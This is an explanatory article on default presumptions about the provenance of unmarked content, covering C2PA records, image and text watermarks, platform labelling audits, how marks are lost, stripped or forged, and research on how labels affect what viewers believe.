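# Default presumptions about provenance and their effect on AI content disclosure

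## What is a presumption about provenance?

The provenance of a picture, text or recording is who or what made it, with what tools, and what happened to it afterwards. A presumption about provenance is what someone assumes about this history until there is evidence otherwise. People and institutions have always needed such presumptions, because most objects carry nothing that shows where they came from. The subject has drawn new attention since generative AI made it easy to produce images, voices and prose that pass for human work, and lawmakers began to require marks on AI output.

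A presumption about provenance is a starting assumption about where an item came from. For the same file, both the assumption and who has to overturn it can vary with the setting. If a photograph of a flooded railway station appears online with no caption, credit or camera data, a viewer scrolling past will either believe that the station flooded or not, probably without noticing any assumption about the picture's origin. The platform hosting it has to show it with a label, show it without one, or take it down. If the picture is then offered as evidence in a U.S. federal lawsuit over flood damage, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering it to produce enough evidence, such as testimony from the photographer, to support a finding that it is what that party claims.

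Each year it gets harder to tell from a picture's content whether AI made it. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, tested twenty detectors of AI images against ten image generators. The best available detector was right 99.5% of the time on generators from 2022 and 76% of the time on those from 2026. An image can be certified as real from its content alone only if a known generator cannot closely reproduce it. Of 3,000 images from Reddit, a 2022 generator could not closely reproduce 1,116, while generators from 2024 failed on between 55 and 79. For nearly all other images, the content cannot show whether they are real, so how people treat them depends on their starting assumption.

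### The terms

California's AI transparency law, S 942, defines content provenance as data embedded in a file or its metadata for verifying the file's authenticity, origin or history of modification. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Watermarking* that American and European policy documents are remarkably consistent on this point. The definition covers the record of a file's history rather than the history itself, so a photograph still has a history after an app deletes that data.

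Disclosure means telling others that AI generated or altered a work. The user, the AI company or the platform can do it. Of the 43 bills and laws that Fábrega and colleagues examined, 26 put the duty on users and 14 on the companies that provide the models. The balance has since shifted toward providers. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog on academic publishing, authors are losing control over whether to disclose, because in August 2026 the EU began to require AI providers to make their systems' output detectable by machine.

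A mark is any sign of origin fixed to an item, such as a hallmark on a spoon, signed metadata in an image file, or a watermark hidden in the image itself. A label is a mark that a person can see. Stripping is the removal or loss of a true mark, deliberate or not, which leaves the item looking as if it never had one. Forgery is giving an item a false mark, which includes moving a genuine mark from another item.

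The term *presumption* comes from law, where it has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. FindLaw's *Presumption*, a legal dictionary entry, defines it as an inference that the law requires from a known fact to another fact that nobody has established. For the photograph, the known fact might be that it carries no AI mark, and the inferred fact that a camera took it. Contrary evidence can overturn a rebuttable presumption but not a conclusive one. If a statute conclusively presumed that every unmarked image was AI-made, the photographer could not overturn that presumption even with the negative, the camera and witnesses.

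The burden of proof has two parts: the burden of producing evidence on a point or else losing it, and the burden of persuasion. Suppose a statute told civil courts to presume, rebuttably, that unmarked photographs came from cameras. The station's owner sues an insurer, and the insurer calls the picture a fake. The insurer must now produce some evidence of that. If it produces none, a rule such as the Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* requires the court to treat the presumed fact as proved. If the insurer produces enough evidence for reasonable minds to conclude that no camera took the picture, the owner must persuade the jury in the ordinary way. The federal version of the rule also shifts only the burden of producing evidence, not the burden of persuasion.

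In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished a mandatory presumption, which the jury must accept, from a permissive one, which the jury may accept or reject and which puts no burden on the defendant. A viewer's hunch about the flooded station is looser than either. It is a habit formed by the pictures that viewer has seen lately, and no legislature can amend it directly. A legal presumption about unmarked pictures can therefore differ from the public's, and someone deciding whether to disclose AI use has to consider both.

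### Three defaults for unmarked content

One possible presumption is that unmarked content is human-made. Much of the case for marking AI output relies on this unstated default. The law firm Slaughter and May wrote that the EU rules should, in theory, help users to see which content AI has touched "and which hasn't". Users can identify the untouched content this way only if almost everything AI has touched carries a mark that survives. Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* that this condition will not hold, since open-source models may add no watermark, and that widespread labelling may teach people to relax about unlabelled content in the very cases where they should be careful.

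Another presumption is that a missing mark shows nothing either way. Hashmi and colleagues built their detector on this principle. It either certifies an image as authentic or abstains, and abstaining does not mean the image is fake. They argue that wrongly certifying a fabricated image gives it undeserved credibility, while an abstention "only leaves content unlabeled". This approach seems right for a newsroom checking a single picture, but it gives the viewer of a busy feed no guidance about nearly everything in it.

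The remaining presumption is that unmarked content is unverified or, in a stronger version, AI-made. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) reach this presumption in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* by asking what would stop people from deleting signed metadata. Anyone checking a file would have to treat missing metadata as suspicious, which is fair only if authentic content carries metadata too. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, takes a similar view. According to *Dream machine* (2026), he thinks that trying to catch everything synthetic is unwinnable and that it is better to build ways to prove what is human.

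Audiences may be growing more suspicious without a rule requiring it. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) warns of a "trust drought" in which people discount text, images and video by default. The Reuters Institute describes writers who expect to be accused of using AI and try to show in advance that their work is human, some by adding typos on purpose.

"Nothing inferred" and "unverified" differ in how a missing mark affects a picture. They are easy to confuse because in both cases nobody claims to know where the picture came from. If the platform infers nothing, the station photograph keeps whatever reach and credibility its other features give it. If the platform treats it as unverified, the photograph loses some of both until someone vouches for it, and the photographer has to find that person.

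### Which marks people strip and which they forge

Holders have an incentive to strip a mark for a property their audience dislikes and to forge a mark for a property it wants. Let *M* be what an item brings its holder with the mark and *U* what it brings without. Stripping is worthwhile when *U* − *M* is greater than the cost of removing the mark plus the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Forging is worthwhile when *M* − *U* is greater than the cost of faking the mark plus the expected penalty for forgery. For one holder and one audience, *U* − *M* and *M* − *U* cannot both be positive, so the holder never has an incentive to both strip and forge the same mark.

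The default affects *U*. Suppose a print sells for 100 unmarked and for 60 with an AI label, so removing the label gains the seller 40. If buyers become suspicious and pay only 60 for unmarked prints, removing the label gains nothing. But if prints with a human-made certificate (a mark stating that a person made the work) still sell for 100, forging a certificate gains 40. The incentive for fraud has shifted from removing labels to forging certificates, and honest painters without certificates lose 40 per print.

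The evidence so far suggests that AI labels are mostly unwanted. Germani and Spitale cite research in which audiences rated AI-assisted art as less authentic and less valuable, so many artists did not disclose their tools. Fábrega and colleagues report that OpenAI developed a watermark for ChatGPT's text but decided not to deploy it. Thirty per cent of surveyed users had said they would stop using ChatGPT if its output carried a watermark. Some of them might not have left, and OpenAI gave other reasons for its decision, including false positives and the ease of removing the watermark.

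Platforms' own reports are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examines an EU database in which platforms must record their moderation decisions. Of about 153 million entries under "Synthetic Media" up to April 2026, roughly 130 million recorded a removal, 19 million a demotion and 1.4 million a label. The heading describes the type of content, not the reason for acting, so the figures cannot show that platforms removed any post because AI had made it. Still, an uploader who saw them would be reluctant to have a post placed in this category.

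Human-made certificates concern the same fact as AI labels but attract the opposite fraud, since people are tempted to add them falsely rather than remove them. The Leiden Law Blog's *(A)I made it, and you should know!* likens marks such as "Books by People" to the controlled designations on French wine, which carry a premium.

The same split affects watermark design. Susser and colleagues note that a traditional watermark, used to authenticate, must be hard to forge, while an AI watermark must be hard to remove. They call the AI watermark the functional opposite of a digital signature, because a signature should break when anyone alters the document and an AI watermark should survive a fair amount of alteration. A scheme that works well for one purpose can therefore be useless for the other. Legislators seem to have recognized at least the problem of removal, since seven of the bills that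 Fábrega and colleagues studied forbid people to remove AI disclosures.

### The comparison with hallmarks

Testing offices in England, called assay offices, have stamped silver with hallmarks for nearly seven centuries. *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, makes the fullest comparison of AI marking with hallmarking. The Code, published in June 2026, is a voluntary guide to meeting the marking and labelling duties in the EU's AI Act. In the comparison, the AI provider is the assay office that stamps the mark, the deployer (the business or public body that publishes the output) is the silversmith who sells the silver, and the member of the public is the shopper who checks it for the mark.

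Much of this holds up. A mark has to survive handling, mean the same thing whoever struck it, and be readable by dealers. The firm also explains well how a mark can be neglected in hand-offs between companies, because each supplier can assume that another is looking after it.

The comparison between AI labels and hallmarks fails because the two marks serve different purposes. A hallmark certifies that the metal is good, so a silversmith selling a sterling spoon wants it there. DLA Piper says the AI label tells the buyer that the spoon is "electroplated rather than sterling", which is a mark a seller would be glad to remove. The firm also compares the tools for removing marks that the Code prohibits to a silver polish made to erase the assay mark. Sellers of sterling would have no use for such a polish, because removing the hallmark only lowers the price. There is obvious demand for tools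 that remove AI labels, which is why the Code needs the rule.

Hallmarks and AI labels also differ in who applies them. DLA Piper credits the hallmark's resistance to forgery to the independent assay office that controls it. An AI provider marks the output of its own system, and some of its customers would rather it did not. The provider is more like a plating works under orders to stamp "plated" on everything it ships. Anyone who models AI labels on hallmarks will therefore look first at defences against forgery, when the more pressing problem is people removing the labels. The comparison works well for certificates that a work is human-made.

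### Two hard cases

Sometimes AI origin makes an item worth more. De Cooman (2023), in *When Art Becomes a Lemon*, recalls that in 2021 a law journal published an article by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, arguing that humans would always be better than machines. The article lacked supporting citations and fell short of academic standards, and the journal probably would not have accepted it from a junior lecturer. By mid-February 2023, more than 200 books in Amazon's Kindle store listed ChatGPT as author or co-author. For those sellers *M* was presumably above *U*, so they had a reason to disclose AI use without being required to, and the relevant fraud was passing off a person's writing as a machine's. Whether sellers are tempted to hide AI origin or to falsely claim it therefore depends on the market rather than the mark, and the temptation can reverse when the novelty wears off.

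Two people can also want different labels on the same item. Germani and Spitale note that someone could forge an AI watermark onto authentic media to discredit it. If a photograph shows a flooded station, an official responsible for the station's flood defences would gain from an AI mark on it, while the photographer would lose. An AI label therefore also needs some protection against forgery, mainly by people other than the work's owner.

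Works made partly by a person and partly by AI are harder cases, because it is unclear which mark would be true. Germani and Spitale describe an artist who generates an image and then paints over it by hand. If the watermark survives, a detector reports AI and misses the painting, but if the paint destroys the watermark, the AI's part goes undetected. They also discuss *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian author Andrea Colamedici published under the invented name Jianwei Xun. He later revealed that he had mixed passages from ChatGPT and Claude with his own, and said that nobody could cleanly separate who wrote what.

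De Cooman proposes borrowing from trade law, which has to assign a country of origin to goods made in several countries. Customs officials ask where the last substantial transformation took place, and the equivalent question for AI content is whether a person's edits substantially transformed the machine's output. Many legislators have avoided the question. Seventeen of the 43 bills and laws in Fábrega and colleagues' collection cover content made with any use of AI, which taken literally would include a spell-checked letter. The EU's Code has separate icons for "generated" and "modified", but DLA Piper notes that the plain "AI" icon is enough to meet the duty.

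The threshold for when human work has transformed an image determines what counts as evasion. Painting over the old watermark is stripping only if the painter's work has not transformed the image, because otherwise the watermark is no longer accurate. People can also avoid the label without removing or faking anything, by editing just enough to cross the threshold. A single icon for every degree of AI use puts the painter in the same class as someone who typed one prompt, which gives the painter more reason than most to want the mark gone.

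## How are provenance marks on AI content lost, removed or forged?

Someone who wants to remove an AI mark or fake a camera's mark has to defeat whatever ties the mark to the content. AI companies and camera makers mostly tie the two together by storing a signed record in the file, next to the content, or by hiding a signal in the content itself. Some also keep fingerprints of their files in a database so that they can match a file to a record it has lost.

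### How a C2PA record works

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The group publicly calls these records Content Credentials. *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* (Katz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have indicated they will adopt the standard. Katz has a stake in the standard's success because he leads policy at Encypher, a company that builds provenance infrastructure.

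If the photographer at the flooded station uses a camera that supports the standard, the camera computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes if even one pixel is changed. It also writes statements, called assertions, about the camera and how the picture was made. It lists the assertions and the hash in a claim, then signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. The assertions, claim and signature together are called a manifest in C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*. The camera embeds the manifest in the image file.

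A signature is of little use if nobody knows whose key made it, so the signer needs a certificate from a certificate authority that vouches for it. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, describes how software called a validator checks a file. The validator verifies the signature and looks for a valid certificate that traces back to the trust list. It then recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If somebody has painted out the water since the camera signed the file, the hashes differ.

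Legitimate edits also change the hash. When the photographer crops the picture in Photoshop, Adobe's software can add a new manifest with a new hash. The new manifest begins with an "opened" action that points to the earlier version, lists the crop, and includes a hash of the old manifest, so nobody can change the earlier history without detection. A picture that a program makes from scratch starts with a "created" action instead.

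Each manifest can also hold a field called *digitalSourceType*, which records whether the content came from a camera, an AI model or a mixture. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), separate values cover content that a model made entirely, existing content that a model altered or enhanced, composites with at least one AI element, and human edits. An AI tool can also record which region it changed and what prompt it received. If an artist reworks a generated image in software that supports the standard, the record shows a generated original followed by human edits, which suits the artist better than a single AI label.

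A valid record shows who signed the file and that the signed parts have not changed since, but not that the signer told the truth. Young and colleagues say that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer, which makes the trust list important. Katz points out that private companies regulate themselves, since firms such as Adobe build the signing tools and also help decide which signers are trustworthy. Katz would like libraries, archives and museums to act as independent custodians.

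### Watermarks and fingerprints

An encoder watermarks an image by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. A matching decoder can recover the pattern later, often even after the image has been compressed or converted to another format. Most watermarks hold little information, sometimes just an identifying number that links to a fuller record elsewhere. Detection is probabilistic, so a decoder will sometimes miss a watermark or detect one that isn't there.

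A text watermark works through the choice of words. A language model writes by choosing each next word from several candidates. Where two words would do equally well, such as "closed" and "shut" in a sentence about the station, a random number normally decides between them. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method that uses a secret key and the preceding few words to decide instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether they fit it. Anthropic announced the watermark for its Claude models on August 14, 2026, to comply with the EU's AI Act. The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

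Longer passages make watermarks easier to detect. In a simplified example, the key randomly sorts the candidate words into two groups at each free choice, and watermarked text uses a word from the favoured group 60% of the time, compared with 50% for ordinary text. Over 100 free choices, ordinary text would use about 50 favoured words, give or take 5, so a count of 60 is only mildly suspicious. Over 1,000 choices, it would use about 500, give or take 16, so a count of 600 would be almost impossible by chance.

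How easily the watermark can be detected depends on the number of free choices Claude makes in the wording, rather than the number of words. Anthropic says that factual passages and code offer fewer of these choices. An essay that Claude only proofread may contain too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected. A translation does carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word.

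Some critics think that watermarking must make writing worse. The Scholarly Kitchen quotes the blogger John Gruber, who expects a tool to produce the best words it can and "not corrupt its output for the sake of watermarking". By Anthropic's account, the watermarking key only replaces the random number that Claude would have used to choose among acceptable words. That would weaken the objection, because the key wouldn't push Claude towards words it would otherwise have rejected. When Google DeepMind watermarked part of the traffic to its Gemini model, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference. These ratings don't fully settle the question for scholars, because exact wording matters more in research papers than in most chats.

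Fingerprinting software computes a compact code from a picture without changing the picture. The code is designed to stay the same, or nearly the same, if a copy is slightly smaller or more compressed. If the station photograph loses its manifest, a platform can compute the code, search a database of signed files and find the original record. An identifying number in a watermark can lead to the same record.

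A recovered record is usually weaker evidence than one still in the file. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from the three methods. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of them the file's hash matched the one in a C2PA manifest that was either still attached or recovered through a watermark. If a platform has recompressed the photograph, the hash no longer matches, and a fingerprint shows only that the photograph looks like the signed file. Two different pictures can also share a fingerprint. Microsoft's team therefore recommends human review and considers fingerprinting unsuitable for high-confidence checks.

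### How marks disappear by accident

C2PA states that it does not protect against the complete removal of a manifest. Most removals require no ill intent. A screenshot creates a new file without the old metadata, and many websites discard metadata from uploaded pictures. A journalist at The Decoder found that the same video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept or lost its credentials depending on how the user saved it.

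In late 2025 The Washington Post posted a Sora video to eight social platforms using their default settings. The original file contained credentials with the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". None of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube indicated that the video was AI-made. One clip is too few to estimate a rate, but the result suggests that discarding credentials was normal practice at the time. Starting in 2027, California will forbid large platforms from stripping such data, which should make this kind of loss rarer.

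Provenance records can also expire, even though the C2PA specification says that a camera's manifest would remain valid indefinitely. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, describes an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State. The image passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. U.S. law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

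### How many AI posts get a label

Ordinary viewers benefit from a mark in a file only if a platform reads it and shows a label. In October 2025, the online publication Indicator tested platforms' labelling by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). At that rate, an uploader could avoid a label about two times in three simply by posting.

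A newer audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, followed in March 2026. The journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms:

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about half |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

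The two audits used different samples, so they don't show a reliable trend. The March figures probably overstate the platforms' performance, because all the test content came from large companies that take part in marking schemes.

Some of the gaps arise because a platform doesn't check for the mark the content carries. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from IPTC, the press standards body behind a widely used photo metadata format, gives examples from the March audit. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised. Meta signals AI origin through IPTC's metadata field, so a platform that checks only for other signals will treat a marked image as unmarked.

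### Deliberate removal

Removing a visible mark takes little skill. Young and colleagues note that tools for removing Sora's visible watermark became widespread online in October 2025. Metadata is no harder to remove on purpose than to lose by accident. Because stripping a mark takes almost no effort, it is worthwhile even when an item gains only a little value from looking unmarked.

Invisible watermarks make removal harder, but less than some legislators hope. California's law requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as that is technically feasible. Young and colleagues think permanent marks are not achievable. They cite methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to images or sound, including the winning entry in a 2024 watermark-removal competition. They expect capable attackers, such as states, to defeat signed metadata,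 watermarks and fingerprints. In August 2026, Indicator looked for tools that detect AI companies' marks. It found them for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the tools.

A public detector lets anyone check a file, but it also lets attackers test their methods against it. Anthropic has kept its text detector in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. The general public can't yet use it to check whether Claude wrote a letter, although anyone can check an image file for Claude's credentials.

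Anthropic says that light editing probably won't completely remove its text watermark, but that replacing every word will. It adds that whether the text is still AI-generated after such a rewrite is debatable. That is a fair point if a person does the rewriting, but if another program does it, the text is still machine-made and the watermark is gone. The Scholarly Kitchen cites conference papers from 2024 and 2025 that found text watermarks of the time easy and cheap to defeat. Those papers predate Claude's watermark, but Young and colleagues say that paraphrasing weakens every text watermarking method.

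### Forged records and false marks

C2PA's designers focused on preventing tampering with records, and forging a signature outright is still impractical. The known forgeries work by getting a genuine signer to sign something false. In the simplest case, described by Katz, someone points a camera at a deepfake on a screen, and the camera signs a true record that it captured an image. Viewers will then take the deepfake for a photograph of a real scene. Sony addresses this by recording depth information, which can reveal that the camera was pointed at a flat surface.

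The best-documented case involves the Nikon Z6 III. Nikon released firmware that added C2PA signing on August 27, 2025, and on September 4 confirmed a fault that let the camera sign an AI image. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) credits the photographer Adam Horshack with finding the flaw. Nikon suspended the service and told customers, in a notice published in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, that it would invalidate the certificates it had already issued. Doing so also removes the backing for genuine photographs that customers had signed in the meantime.

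Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but this also didn't fully work, according to Golaszewski and colleagues. Months later, one validator, Adobe Inspect, still reported the signature on the AI image as valid, while another, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA had made checks for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns. Someone who forges a record with a compromised certificate can therefore target people whose software won't detect the forgery.

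Golaszewski and colleagues also altered the time and place attached to signed images. Validators displayed the changed timestamps without warning. In a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, the team changed the GPS location, which lay outside the signed part of the file, and a validator showed the false location. In the case of the flooded station, this would be enough to pass off a real picture of one flood as evidence of another. The team recommends against relying on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures for now. Google and version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of its suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the team's concerns.

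C2PA says its conformance programme ensures that products creating credentials meet stringent technical and security requirements. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that certification rests largely on what companies report about themselves, without source code review, and that the programme sets no security requirements for validators. They studied an early version of the programme, so its checks on signing products may have improved since. However, the Nikon image is mainly a problem of validators, whereas C2PA's assurance is about the products that create credentials.

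Forgers can also put AI marks on real content. Anyone can paste a visible AI label onto a photograph. Copying an invisible watermark from one image to another is difficult but possible, according to Young and colleagues, and the detector will then return a valid identifying number that belongs to a different picture. This is similar to transposition, in which someone cuts a genuine hallmark out of one piece and sets it into another. Fingerprints can reveal the forgery, because the fingerprint on file for that number won't match the picture being checked.

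### When a true record misleads

Some deceptions don't require a false record. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a blog post about the report by Young and colleagues, introduces the term "sociotechnical provenance attacks" for deceptions that can make authentic content appear synthetic and vice versa. These attacks exploit how people interpret marks as well as weaknesses in the marks.

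In the report's main example, someone makes one trivial AI edit to a real photograph. The resulting record is accurate, since AI did modify part of the image, but a platform that reduces it to an "AI" label will lead viewers to dismiss the whole photograph. That label would be enough for the official responsible for the station's flood defences to discredit the photograph. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers which region changed, with a thumbnail of the original, so that they can judge whether the edit mattered. They also point out that people already use AI detection results to dismiss authentic content.

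In the opposite example, an AI image carries a record of camera capture signed with a stolen certificate. The report's defence is a validator with an up-to-date list of trusted signers, which would reject the certificate once someone had reported the theft. Golaszewski and colleagues found that some certified validators accept certificates that their issuers have already revoked, so this defence looks weaker than it does in Microsoft's diagrams.

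How hard a provenance record is to forge also depends on where it is signed. An AI company signs on its own servers, where outsiders can't easily interfere, but a camera or laptop is in the hands of its owner, who may have a reason to cheat. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence records without secure hardware inside it. AI companies' records are hard to forge, but uploaders mostly want to remove them, which is easy. People are more likely to want to fake camera records, and the equipment that makes those is easier to attack.

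### Who doesn't mark at all

Some AI content never carries a provenance mark. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can run it on their own computer and choose whether to run any watermarking code with it. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from such models to carry no disclosures. Laws are easier to enforce against the sites that host the models than against people who already have copies.

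Some companies have also not joined the schemes. As of August 2026, Katz reports, the image generator Midjourney embedded no C2PA manifest and had given no date for doing so. Apple had not committed to the standard either, so iPhone photographs lack the signed record that would distinguish them from AI images. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labelling. Those figures predate the EU's marking duty and have probably risen.

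Even a company that watermarks its AI text can leave some of it without a reliable mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support the text watermark, some of them released before the duty began. Six of the older ones may not carry it reliably under some settings. Text that Claude wrote before Anthropic added the watermark has no mark.

### What each mark proves

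A C2PA record is evidence when present, but its absence shows nothing by itself, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Much the same is true of the other marks, though they prove different things when found.

| Mark | If a check finds it | If a check doesn't find it |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA record that passes validation | The signer signed this file, and its protected parts have not changed since. The signer's statements may still be false. | The file may never have had a record, or an upload, screenshot or person may have removed it. |
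| Image watermark | The image probably came from, or passed through, a particular company's system. Forgery is possible. | The image may be a photograph, the work of another company's model, or an AI image whose watermark somebody removed. |
| Claude's text watermark | Claude probably chose many of the words, whether as writer, translator or heavy editor. | A person or another AI may have written the text, or it may be too short, too factual or too heavily rewritten. |
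| Fingerprint match | The file looks like one in the database. A person should compare them. | The database has no similar file. |
| Visible label | Someone applied a label, or a platform read a mark in the file. | The platform may have missed or ignored a mark. |

Two marks on the same file can also contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues showed that an image can have a valid C2PA record that labels it a person's edit and a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. They classified all 3,500 of their test images correctly by checking both marks, but they knew of no platform or public tool that did this.

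## What does a missing mark show, and what do people infer from it?

A missing mark can change the odds that a picture was made by AI, but it can't prove where the picture came from. How much the odds change depends on how often AI content and human content carry marks.

### The correct inference

Suppose a feed contains 1,000 pictures, half of them AI-made. AI marks survive on 30% of the AI pictures, so 150 have a mark and 350 don't. One per cent of the human pictures carry a mark showing they are human-made, such as a camera's signed record, so 5 have a mark and 495 don't. That leaves 845 unmarked pictures, and 350 of them (41%) are AI-made.

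For the general case, let *a* be the share of content that is AI-made, *m* the share of AI content whose mark survives, and *h* the share of human content with a human-made mark. If nobody adds false marks, Bayes' rule (the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence) gives the chance that an unmarked item is AI-made:

*a*(1 − *m*) / [*a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)]

With *a* at one half, the results look like this:

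| AI content whose mark survives (*m*) | Human content with a human-made mark (*h*) | Chance that an unmarked item is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 41% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% |
| 30% | 90% | 88% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |

A missing mark is evidence that a person made the item if *m* is larger than *h*, and evidence that AI made it if *h* is larger. When the two are equal, as in the last row, the viewer learns nothing from a missing mark and should rely on *a* alone. Each of the three defaults for unmarked content (human-made, nothing inferred, unverified) is therefore right under some marking conditions and wrong under others.

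On social media today, *m* is probably above *h* but far from 95%. Indicator's first audit found labels on a third of AI posts, and *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites another audit in which platforms labelled 61% of test uploads that carried standard AI marks. Even at 61%, an unlabelled picture in the half-AI feed would have a 28% chance of being AI-made.

The share of AI content matters at least as much, and nobody knows it for most feeds. With *m* at 30% and *h* at 1%, an unmarked picture has a 7% chance of being AI-made if AI makes a tenth of the pictures, and 86% if AI makes nine tenths.

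As AI marking improves, fewer fakes get through unmarked, but each one that does is more convincing. When 30% of marks survive, a viewer who reasons correctly gives an unmarked picture a 59% chance of being human-made. When 95% survive, that chance rises to 95%. A fake flood picture with its mark stripped is therefore more believable under the second system.

The averages are also misleading because people who strip marks don't choose pictures at random. Suppose that 480 of the 500 AI pictures are harmless and 24 of those lose their marks by accident. The other 20 are fake disaster scenes, and their makers strip the marks from all of them. Suppose also that none of the 500 human pictures has a mark, and that 20 of them show real disasters. Only 8% of all the unmarked pictures are AI-made, but half of the unmarked disaster pictures are. A viewer who has learned from the feed as a whole that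 unmarked pictures are usually real will greatly underestimate how often the unmarked disaster pictures, which matter most, are fake.

### The implied truth effect

Before AI images became common, psychologists had noticed people drawing conclusions from missing labels. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, studied the warnings Facebook attached to false news stories after the 2016 U.S. election. Fact-checkers can't check everything, so a headline without a warning might be true or might be unchecked. The researchers showed mathematically that a reader using Bayes' rule will believe such a headline a little more than if there were no warnings.

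They then tested this on 5,271 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For one group, six of the twelve false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, a control group that saw no tags rated the false headlines 0.220 on average. The group that saw tags rated the tagged headlines lower, at 0.187, but the untagged false headlines higher, at 0.229. It also rated true headlines slightly higher than the control group did. Of the participants asked about untagged headlines, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified them.

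These effects are small. The rise for untagged headlines was about a third the size of the fall for tagged ones, but it applied to three times as many headlines.

A second experiment, with 1,568 people, put a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of 16 false headlines and asked participants which stories they would share. The control group would consider sharing 29.8% of false stories, while participants who saw the stamps would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped stories and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. The researchers had told participants how the stamps worked, and only 4 of the 20 unstamped headlines were false, so a missing stamp lowered the chance that a headline was false from 50% to 20%. Participants therefore had good reason to trust unstamped headlines more, but this made them more willing to share the false ones that remained.

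For a third group, the researchers also put a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The same share of true and false headlines now had a stamp, as in the last row of the table above, so an unstamped headline was as likely to be false as true. The implied truth effect disappeared and reversed slightly. The equivalent for AI would be to mark human work as well as AI work.

### Do AI labels have the same effect?

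An AI label gives an image's origin, but viewers mostly want to know whether the post is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested whether people keep these questions apart. In April 2025 they showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the U.S. and the EU. Twelve posts had human-made images and twelve had AI images, and in each set half the posts made true claims and half made false ones. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and the last saw wrong labelling on a third of the posts.

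Labels helped a little with false claims that came with AI images, the posts that worry lawmakers. Participants rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people in the groups with labels were also more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims that came with AI images. Overall, they were worse at telling true claims from false ones than the group without labels. The difference was tiny and only just statistically significant, so it is better evidence that labels didn't help overall than that they did harm.

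Half of the AI images in this experiment accompanied true claims, so the labels gave no information about whether a claim was true, but participants treated them as if they did. That may be sensible outside the experiment, if AI images accompany false claims more often than photographs do. It still leaves people vulnerable to the old trick of putting a false date on a genuine photograph. If someone posts a photograph of a station that flooded years ago and says it was taken this morning, it will rightly have no AI label, and viewers used to labels may trust the post more for that reason.

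Participants also followed wrong labels on AI images much as they followed correct ones. Among those who had seen only correct labels, 67.3% said they had noticed AI images without labels, although there were none. The question may have prompted this answer. Still, 75.7% of the people who saw labels wanted them on real platforms, a larger share than the labels' effect on their judgement seems to justify.

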